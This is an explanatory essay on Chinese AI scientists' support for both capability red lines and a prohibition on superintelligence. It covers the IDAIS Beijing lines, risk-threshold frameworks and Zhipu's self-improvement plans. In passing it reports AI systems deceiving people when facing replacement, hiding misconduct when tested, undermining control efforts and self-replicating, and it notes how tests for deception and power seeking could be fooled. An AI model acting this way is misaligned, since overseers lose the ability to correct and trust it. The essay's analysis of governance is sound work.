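# Chinese AI scientists on capability red lines and a ban on superintelligence

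## The scientists and what each has signed

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the best-known Chinese voices on the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2025 all four signed an international appeal for red lines, meaning limits that no AI system may cross. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, released a separate appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence. All four also backed this appeal, though the evidence for two of them is second-hand.

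Supporting both red lines and a ban on superintelligence looks odd at first. Someone who asks for red lines seems to accept that AI will keep getting stronger and wants only a few things prohibited, while someone who asks for a ban objects to reaching superintelligence at all.

### The two remedies

A red line is a limit that no AI system or developer may cross, whatever the benefit. Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, lead organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), distinguish limits on how people use AI, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine, from limits on how AI systems behave. A capability red line depends on what a system can do, such as copy itself without approval, and applies even if nobody has misused the ability yet.

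The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a conditional prohibition, which is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions hold. The two conditions are scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Until both hold, a developer would have to wait to build superintelligence, even if none of its systems had ever done anything alarming.

In this debate, superintelligence means AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The definition includes both "most" and "all" because FLI's usage varies. The introduction to the statement describes systems that outperform everyone at "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), has only "most". A ban would apply earlier under the press release's definition.

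Since September 2026, US official documents have used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry promptly said that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). An American official who speaks of developing "super intelligence" may therefore mean only better chatbots, and talks between governments on "super intelligence" may not cover what the four scientists want to prohibit.

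### The people

**Andrew Yao** is a theoretical computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, he is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, and his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, supplies graduates to some of the country's leading AI start-ups. His standing with the government is high but informal. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Yao gives his warnings about AI at home as well as abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that, if people did nothing, "we are going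 to be eliminated".

**Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, is now a chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists have done much of the work on red lines. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a multinational review of the science, launched by the British government. Singer and colleagues do not include him among the notable figures who built China's AI safety body, and any advice he gives Beijing appears to be informal.

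**Xue Lan** is a scholar of science and technology policy and has perhaps the closest government ties of the four. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that it always remain under human control. In 2024 he and Yao joined other researchers in writing "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems.

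**Zeng Yi** works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and safety at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a conference biography, lists him as a board member of China's national committee on the governance of new-generation AI, a formal advisory role. He has also served on the UN's advisory body on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and he briefed the UN Security Council in 2023.

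Fu Ying and Brian Tse also belong to this circle. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI hosted a safety forum at the 2025 World AI Conference, according to its *Special Edition*.

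### CnAISDA and its tie to the state

Yao, Xue and Zeng are also all in the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that wants superintelligence stopped. Fu Ying is not listed on the association's website, but she became its public advocate. In a newspaper article and at an event in Paris alongside the February 2025 international AI summit, she presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up.

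CnAISDA is only loosely equivalent to the British and American institutes, which began as new government organisations. It is a network of existing bodies: universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not itself evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities, though several of its members do. It mainly represents China in international discussions of AI safety, and it also advises the government.

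It is harder to establish whose authority CnAISDA speaks with. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they could not determine which part of the government gave that support. Several ministries and regulators share responsibility for AI. They tentatively suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which had recently taken a larger role.

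The vagueness is useful to the Chinese government. In 2024 rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai were presenting themselves as China's safety institute, and a network meant the leadership didn't have to choose between them. It also leaves the government free to adopt the association's ideas or ignore them. But it makes China's position harder for outsiders to work out, because Yao or Xue may speak with official approval on one occasion and only as a professor on the next.

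CnAISDA, which has official backing, circulated six proposals at its Paris launch. One called for scientists and governments to reach consensus on risks and red lines, with early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten humanity. None proposed a ban on superintelligence, but FLI did not issue its appeal for one until eight months later, so the omission is weak evidence of what the association thinks of a ban.

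### Who signed what

The table below shows whether each of the six people signed each of nine public documents, listed by date. "Signed" means the organisers, the signer or the signer's university confirm the signature. "Reported" means the evidence comes from someone else. "Not listed" means the name is not on the list of signatories under the statement. "Unconfirmed" means the available lists are partial or the records conflict.

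| Document | Andrew Yao | Zhang Ya-Qin | Xue Lan | Zeng Yi | Fu Ying | Brian Tse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Reported | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Unconfirmed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| IDAIS Oxford (2023) | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
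| IDAIS Beijing (2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| IDAIS Venice (2024) | Signed | Unconfirmed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| IDAIS Shanghai (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Signed | Reported | Reported | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
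| IDAIS London (2026) | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The two earliest documents came from American non-profits. In March 2023, FLI published the pause letter, a request that laboratories stop training their most powerful systems for six months; MIRI names Zeng as a signer. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zhang and Zeng among three Chinese signers at the launch. Yao and Xue may have added their names later.

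The entries for the first four dialogues follow the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Oxford names match those in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One directory of participants marks Zhang as a signer of the Venice statement, but his name is missing under the statement itself. He was one of the scientists who convened that meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms only the university's own two signers, Yao and Zhang.

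The entries for the Statement on Superintelligence matter most to the puzzle, but some are better sourced than others. FLI itself named Yao as a signatory in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The source for Zhang is a South Korean newspaper report, Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The source for Xue is a remark Zeng made on 30 April 2026, when the two men spoke by video link to a Capitol Hill discussion convened by US Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that the physicist Max Tegmark, "Professor Lan Xue, and me, all together" had put forward the superintelligence statement, and he went on to describe what "we" meant by wanting to stop superintelligence.

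Zeng was speaking off the cuff in a second language, and "put forward" cannot be quite right, since FLI wrote the text. Still, his remark most naturally means that both men had backed the statement. Xue was on the same panel, and his published answers contain neither a correction nor an endorsement. His institute's later account, Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), reproduces his replies to Sanders, which discuss Chinese regulation and cooperation with the United States but don't mention a prohibition. Xue probably supports the statement, but his support is the least well documented of the four.

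The evidence of support for red lines is firmer. All four men are listed on the Global Call and signed the March 2024 IDAIS statement in Beijing, where participants proposed specific red lines. Fu also signed the Beijing statement. There is no confirmed signature on the prohibition from her or Tse, so on present evidence the question of backing both remedies arises only for the four men.

A signature is weak evidence of a person's detailed views. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence means agreeing with one sentence. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who would probably disagree about how to enforce it. The organisers of the Global Call give examples of red lines but endorse none of them, and they caution that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's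 views. Xue's signature on the Global Call is good evidence that he wants governments to agree on red lines, but it does not show which ones he wants.

The IDAIS statements are better evidence of what their signatories think, because the participants work out the text together over several days before signing. Signatories were usually in the room and could have objected. A missing name may mean only that the person did not attend, so Zeng's absence from the Shanghai list does not show that he had changed his mind.

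These people signed as individuals. The Global Call lets individuals and organisations sign separately, and Zeng's Beijing institute signed as well as Zeng. Tsinghua University, where Yao, Zhang and Xue work, is not on the list of organisations, and neither is CnAISDA.

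## What the red lines would forbid

Supporters of red lines say the lines would restrict very little. Each would forbid one danger, such as an AI system that copies itself without permission, so a laboratory could still build a better medical model. Rival states that agree on almost nothing else can still agree that they don't want AI-designed plagues, so the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the lowest common denominator among states.

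Supporters also say that outsiders can test whether a system has crossed a line. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yao, Zhang and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), he and eight colleagues write that a workable line is clear enough to measure, concerns something obviously unacceptable and applies everywhere.

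They also want compliance to be hard. They say a simple filter on a system's outputs should not be enough, and developers should have to give the high-confidence guarantees that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. This fits less well with the claim that red lines would require little. If nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a large language model, strict enforcement would also keep many useful systems off the market.

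### The five Beijing lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists agreed on in Beijing that March, sets five red lines, and the signatories meant to add more. Some limit what a system can do, while others limit what it does or helps people do. The difference matters because testers can look for an ability before a system is released, but a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards.

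The first red line, on autonomous replication or improvement, forbids any system that can duplicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. Because this line limits what a system can do, testers can check for it in a sealed environment. The exception for human approval makes the line harder to apply, because a system that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without permission too, unless something outside it prevents this. Read strictly, the line forbids any system with the skill, but a looser reading forbids only unauthorised copying, which would make it a limit on conduct rather than capability.

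The exception also allows recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, provided that people approve the work and take some part in it. The Global Call's organisers give a similar red line as an example, but theirs omits the word "assistance" and requires only human authorisation. A laboratory director who approved a fully automated research run would arguably breach the Beijing line but comply with the later one.

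The red line on power seeking would forbid a system from taking actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". Testers can give a system opportunities to gain power, but if it takes none, they learn only that it passed up those particular opportunities, perhaps because it recognised the test. "Unduly" is also hard to judge. An AI agent that rents extra computing time to finish a job has gained a little power, and somebody has to decide whether that was too much. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power. That rule would be far broader, since most capable agents could do so in principle.

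Under the weapons red line, no system should give people substantial extra help in designing weapons of mass destruction or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Testing for extra help means comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't, and the result depends on whom the testers recruit. Russell and his colleagues concede that such a line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice varies with the user's intent and background knowledge.

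For cyberattacks, the signatories again set the limit on ability, saying that no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This is probably the easiest of the five lines to test, because testers can build a mock network and see whether the system breaks in. They still have to estimate how much harm the same skill would do to real victims.

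The deception line also limits an ability. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. The purpose is to keep the tests for those four reliable, but passing a test for deception is only weak evidence that a system hasn't crossed this line, since a system that can deceive its testers might well pass.

Enforcement would start with developers, who would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met global standards. These are demanding terms for rival countries. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the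 next day. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not record any commitment to the audits.

### What the later dialogues changed

Before the Beijing list existed, at the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists wanted developers to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross red lines. For the most advanced models, developers would have to do this during training as well as before release, according to the text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Venice in September 2024, the signatories cited the Beijing lines as examples of limits that developers must show their systems will not cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also proposes an international body that could eventually set standards for checking compliance.

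By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories were more alarmed. They wrote that some existing systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI describes these lines as "behavioral".

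The Shanghai demand would allow only red lines that can be verified, but it also emphasises behaviour, which is harder to verify in advance than ability. Of the five Beijing lines, the one on cyberattacks would be fairly easy to verify and the one on power-seeking would be hard. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, that scientists can work out which abilities to test and what evidence to require, but that politics will still affect where the red lines go.

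The London statement of April 2026 does not contain the words "red line". Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories took it as given that dangerous abilities exist. They said some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and they expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

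Most of their remedies concern who gets access to these abilities and when. Governments and developers would agree, in a legal compact, on levels of cyber ability that trigger testing and a delayed release. Trusted defenders would get a new model early so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers would check the identity of people using the most dangerous models, and suppliers of synthetic DNA and other genetic material would have to screen orders.

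The Beijing red line would forbid any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The London proposals would allow such a model but give it to defenders first, so they aim to contain the ability's spread rather than forbid it. The change is less complete in biology, because the signatories still hope to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, from learning dangerous material. They want developers to remove that material from the training data.

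The signatories did not withdraw any of the Beijing lines. The difference is partly because London's subject was narrower, covering malicious use, but the main reason is probably that AI systems had since gained some of the abilities the signatories had hoped to prevent in 2024.

### Zeng Yi's alternative

Zeng signed the Beijing statement, but in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, he, Guan and colleagues call its five red lines "somewhat ad hoc". They accept that the statement was a first step, but object that no theory explains why the list has these five lines or how to revise it as the technology changes.

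Their own model divides an AI catastrophe into three phases. First, a trigger inside or outside the system causes a critical fault. The system then fails, meaning it departs from its purpose and starts to harm people. Finally, the harm escalates until it threatens human existence. Each phase has a matching defence: screening out dangerous triggers, detecting and containing failures quickly, and putting obstacles between a failure and a catastrophe so that people have time to act. These defences are meant to work even when a system's built-in ethics have failed.

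From this they derive four lines and fit the Beijing five into them.

| Proposed line | Beijing lines it takes in | Gap the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight | Deception; power seeking | Nobody has defined which decisions are critical enough to need oversight |
| AI must not help anyone take deliberate action against masses of people without their consent | None | Some mass actions have society's approval and need exceptions |
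| AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems unless people authorise it | Cyberattacks; power seeking in part | Formal rules have grey areas, so AI could sway huge numbers of people on social media while obeying them |
| AI must not independently research technologies that don't benefit humanity | Autonomous replication or improvement; assisting weapon development | Nobody has specified which technologies these are |

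The line on mass action is a real addition because it covers mass surveillance and manipulation, and would also apply if AI helped one person take control of every self-driving car. The treatment of weapons is less convincing. The Beijing line covers helping people design weapons, whereas Zeng and colleagues put weapons under independent research by AI. A system that answers a terrorist's questions isn't doing independent research, so that line wouldn't cover it. Their line on mass action might, but they don't put weapons there.

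The new lines are also vaguer than those on the Beijing list, which makes them harder to test. "Technologies that don't benefit humanity" is a much less specific criterion than a cyberattack that causes serious losses. The framework covers more dangers than the Beijing list, but only existential risks that AI causes directly. It leaves out, for example, a nuclear strike by a country that fears a rival's progress in AI.

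In their introduction, the authors report that researchers consider proposals to relinquish the technology "historically unfeasible" and prefer specific red lines. They attribute this view to others but don't dispute it. The remark is striking from Zeng, who has also backed a prohibition on superintelligence, although postponing the most powerful form of a technology is different from giving it up altogether.

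### From lines to thresholds

Engineers need a more measurable standard than a rule that no system should be able to do a certain thing. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, tried to provide one in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

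Each red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line before it serves as an early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer must add safeguards and control how people use the model. At the red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line comes from an earlier proposal, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named after the principle that safety should advance in step with ability.

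The partners have since updated the framework to version 2.0, which sets red and yellow lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, published a companion for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk from where a model runs, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope.

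The Beijing lines on replication and cyberattacks apply to what a system can do, wherever it runs. Tse and colleagues use a method in which two equally capable models can carry different risks. They want warning levels set more cautiously for open-weight models because a company can watch for misuse of a model it keeps on its own servers and withdraw it, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

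The open-weight companion leaves out loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. This is debatable because, by its own account, nobody can reverse an open release. If a downloaded model began to resist control, its developer could not shut down every copy.

Developers elsewhere have written their own frameworks with different thresholds, so a capability that crosses one company's red line could count as only an early warning at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they also differ on how often to test and on whether a developer should delete a dangerous model or pause work on it.

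### Whether AI systems have already crossed the lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 leading models when it launched the framework and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already reached a more alarming conclusion about self-replication. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan Xudong and colleagues reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves without human help in at least half of their trials. Critics replied that the researchers had told the models to do this and equipped them for it, and that copying itself in a laboratory does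 not show that a model could survive on the internet while people try to remove it. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a broader set of tests. Models managed many of the separate steps but did not pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. Newer models are much more capable than those tested.

The disagreement is partly about what the Beijing line means. On the strict reading, the Fudan models crossed it, because they had the ability and needed no help. On the loose reading, the researchers' instruction counts as human approval, so the models did nothing forbidden.

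The evidence on cyberattacks has changed since the Shanghai tests. According to the London statement published by Tsinghua AIR, by April 2026 frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in some of the world's most closely examined software, including every major operating system and browser. The signatories thought AI-enabled attacks were likely to cause significant damage within a year.

Systems with these abilities are at least close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and some may have crossed it. But the line concerns attacks a system can carry out on its own, and the signatories do not say how much human help the systems needed.

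The Global Call's organisers cite an OpenAI rule as an example of a red line already in use. If a model passes a critical level of cyber ability, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI adopted the rule voluntarily and applies it itself. Because development can resume once the safeguards are specified, the rule controls how the company handles a dangerous ability but does not forbid it.

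The evidence on weapons and deception is less clear. The London signatories say AI helps people substantially more with virology protocols than the internet alone does, but that by mid-2025 it could assist non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work. The Shanghai signatories' examples of deception are worrying, but a system crosses the Beijing line only if it consistently misleads its overseers. There is no agreed measure of power seeking, so nobody can say whether a system has crossed the red line on it.

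### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call, launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have it in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments would have missed that deadline even if they had kept to the organisers' own timetable, which only called for them, by the same date, to start a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a joint ministerial statement to launch talks on a treaty.

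The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months. They report that the same six subjects came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from one of the meetings, lists seven subjects, including AI control of critical infrastructure, but cautions that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus among the participants.

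By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop, by late 2027, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

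## The case for prohibiting superintelligence, and whether it fits with red lines

A red line rules out a particular ability or action, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would rule out a whole kind of AI. According to Hardin's press release, it asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The press release is dated 27 March 2026 on FLI's website, but the statement came out in October 2025.

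### What the statement asks for

The first condition is that scientists agree, before anyone builds superintelligence, that it will be safe and controllable. They would not need proof or unanimity. The second condition is public consent. The prohibition would stay if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it safe.

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met. A poll of academic researchers might find no consensus on safety even if a poll of laboratory staff found one. It is also unclear which public has to agree. In an American poll that FLI published alongside the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but an American poll can't establish whether a laboratory in Beijing has the public's support. The statement also includes no enforcer, treaty or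 penalty, and neither of FLI's two definitions of superintelligence includes a test for when a system has reached it.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The Future of Life Institute introduces the statement as a way to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that common knowledge is worth having even without a specific policy. He takes the statement to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a laboratory could not avoid the prohibition by renaming its project.

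Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could well cause human extinction. That fairly describes the first condition but leaves out the second, public support. The signatories also disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end. Yoshua Bengio discusses what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far".

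### Zeng Yi's "not yet"

Of the four Chinese scientists, Zeng has argued for the prohibition most fully. The main evidence is his remarks on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026. According to the transcript in Pekingnology, he said that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so, and that "the world has not been ready to welcome superintelligence".

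Zeng also told the panel that a completely safe AI may be impossible. He based this on the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that mathematics cannot have the complete and mechanically decidable foundation that David Hilbert had hoped for. Their results mean that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but they don't rule out a safety proof for a particular program designed to be checked. Nobody has such a proof for today's large models, so Zeng may be right in practice for a different reason. He still wants people to "maximize the level of safety before we move up".

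Zeng gave more of his reasons in 彭 and 曾 (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a Chinese-language interview that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed on 9 January 2026. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose tool that approaches or reaches the human level, and superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness, that surpasses people in every respect. He fears that even a slight mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in disaster, because its abilities would magnify the error. Developers now teach models human values largely by training them on people's feedback, and he thinks this will probably fail with superintelligence. He adds that current models have deceived people when faced with being replaced, and have hidden misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested.

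But Zeng also hopes for a good superintelligence. He told the Sanders panel that it could be "super altruistic", with compassion and moral intuition, and that humans might live beside it in a "symbiotic society". He argued that people would have to improve as well, because AI learns from human conduct. If humans treat weaker animals badly, they teach AI to treat humans the same way. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he said. His opposition to superintelligence is therefore temporary, though it could last a long time. MIRI records that he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that it might take decades to give superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind.

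Zeng's hope only partly fits the statement. In the interview he says it would be safer for superintelligence to develop morality by itself than to depend only on rules that people impose. Such a system might be safe without being controllable, and the statement requires both. He does not explain who would decide if an altruistic superintelligence and people disagreed.

He also sounds milder in the party newspaper than he did in Washington. On the panel he talked about wanting to "stop" superintelligence. In *People's Daily* the interviewer, Peng Fei, presented the statement as a call to hold off (暂缓), and Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) put "prohibition" in quotation marks and add "temporary". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*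 explains that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party but have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled its view. The interview shows that the party's newspaper was willing to print Zeng's worry, but it is not evidence that the party wants a prohibition.

The milder wording may also be Zeng's own preference, since he has never treated a short pause as sufficient. Explaining in May 2023 why he had signed the pause letter, he told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that developers were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that six months would not be enough to think the risks through and guard against them (沈, 2023).

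### What the other three have said

In June 2025 Yao predicted that large models would "deceive people" once they were intelligent enough, and he asked for more attention to AI's "existential risks". MIRI takes both remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. He made them four months before the statement appeared, so they show that he was worried but not why he thought a prohibition was the right response. Deception is already one of the five Beijing red lines, and it may link the two remedies, because if models can fool their testers, tests for red lines become unreliable and stopping earlier is safer. That would be a good reason for Yao to support both, but there is no record of him giving it.

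A search turned up no published reasons from Zhang Ya-Qin or Xue Lan for backing the prohibition. Xue's remarks on the Sanders panel make his support harder to interpret. He praised China's "agile" approach, in which regulators act quickly, accept some gaps and update the rules later. Prohibiting a technology before it exists hardly fits this approach. Xue also said governments should avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, "except for clear danger to public interest". Superintelligence might qualify as a clear danger, but he didn't say it does.

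### Sanders's permanent ban

Sanders went much further four months later. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for offenders and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The regulator would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The ban would remain unless Congress changed the law, regardless of scientific agreement or public support.

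The ban would also start at a much lower level of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Zeng calls a system with those abilities AGI and thinks it has broad uses. Some companies may already have built one. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Zeng's appearance on the panel therefore does not mean he supports the bill, which would permanently forbid systems he wants people to have.

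The bill shows that one law could contain both a ban on superintelligence and capability red lines. Besides superintelligence, it would ban systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, however limited those systems were in other ways.

### The chief executive who signed

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, is also on FLI's list of signatories, as Peng Zhang. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight AI companies, including Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and finds that he was the only leader of any of them to sign. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Zhang had also signed the Beijing red lines, according to the participants' directory, *International Dialogues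 on AI Safety*.

Less than a year later, Zhipu raised about $5 billion, largely for what it calls "fully self-training". In its share filing, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the company defines this as a loop of recursive self-improvement. Each model would train in environments built by the previous one, and the models would generate training data and help improve the software they run on. About 60% of the net proceeds would go to this system, the next model and the computing power for both. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that co-founder Tang Jie calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight.

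This doesn't clearly contradict the signature, because Zhipu's stated goal is AGI and the statement prohibits superintelligence. But there is no obvious reason for a self-improving loop to stop at the human level. Three weeks before the statement came out, Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on (The Standard, *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*). If the concept is that vague, it would be hard for the company to know when to stop short of it.

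The plan may conflict sooner with the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which requires human approval and assistance. People are still heavily involved. The filing mentions human spot checks on the training data, and 凤凰网's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) says such schemes will need frequent human guidance in the short term. But the same article reports that Zhipu sees the biggest challenge as getting the model to judge itself, decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes. If Zhipu succeeds, it will remove much of the human assistance that the red line requires.

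Zhang Peng could still be sincere. He might want every developer to stop but refuse to stop alone, since a binding prohibition would hold back his rivals too. This is a guess, and his signature has not visibly changed what Zhipu builds.

### One laboratory under both remedies

Suppose a laboratory asks its best model to design a successor, and staff review every design, approve each step and help run the training. The Beijing red line permits this because the system is improving itself with human approval and assistance. But if the goal is superintelligence, the prohibition forbids the work from the start, however careful the staff are.

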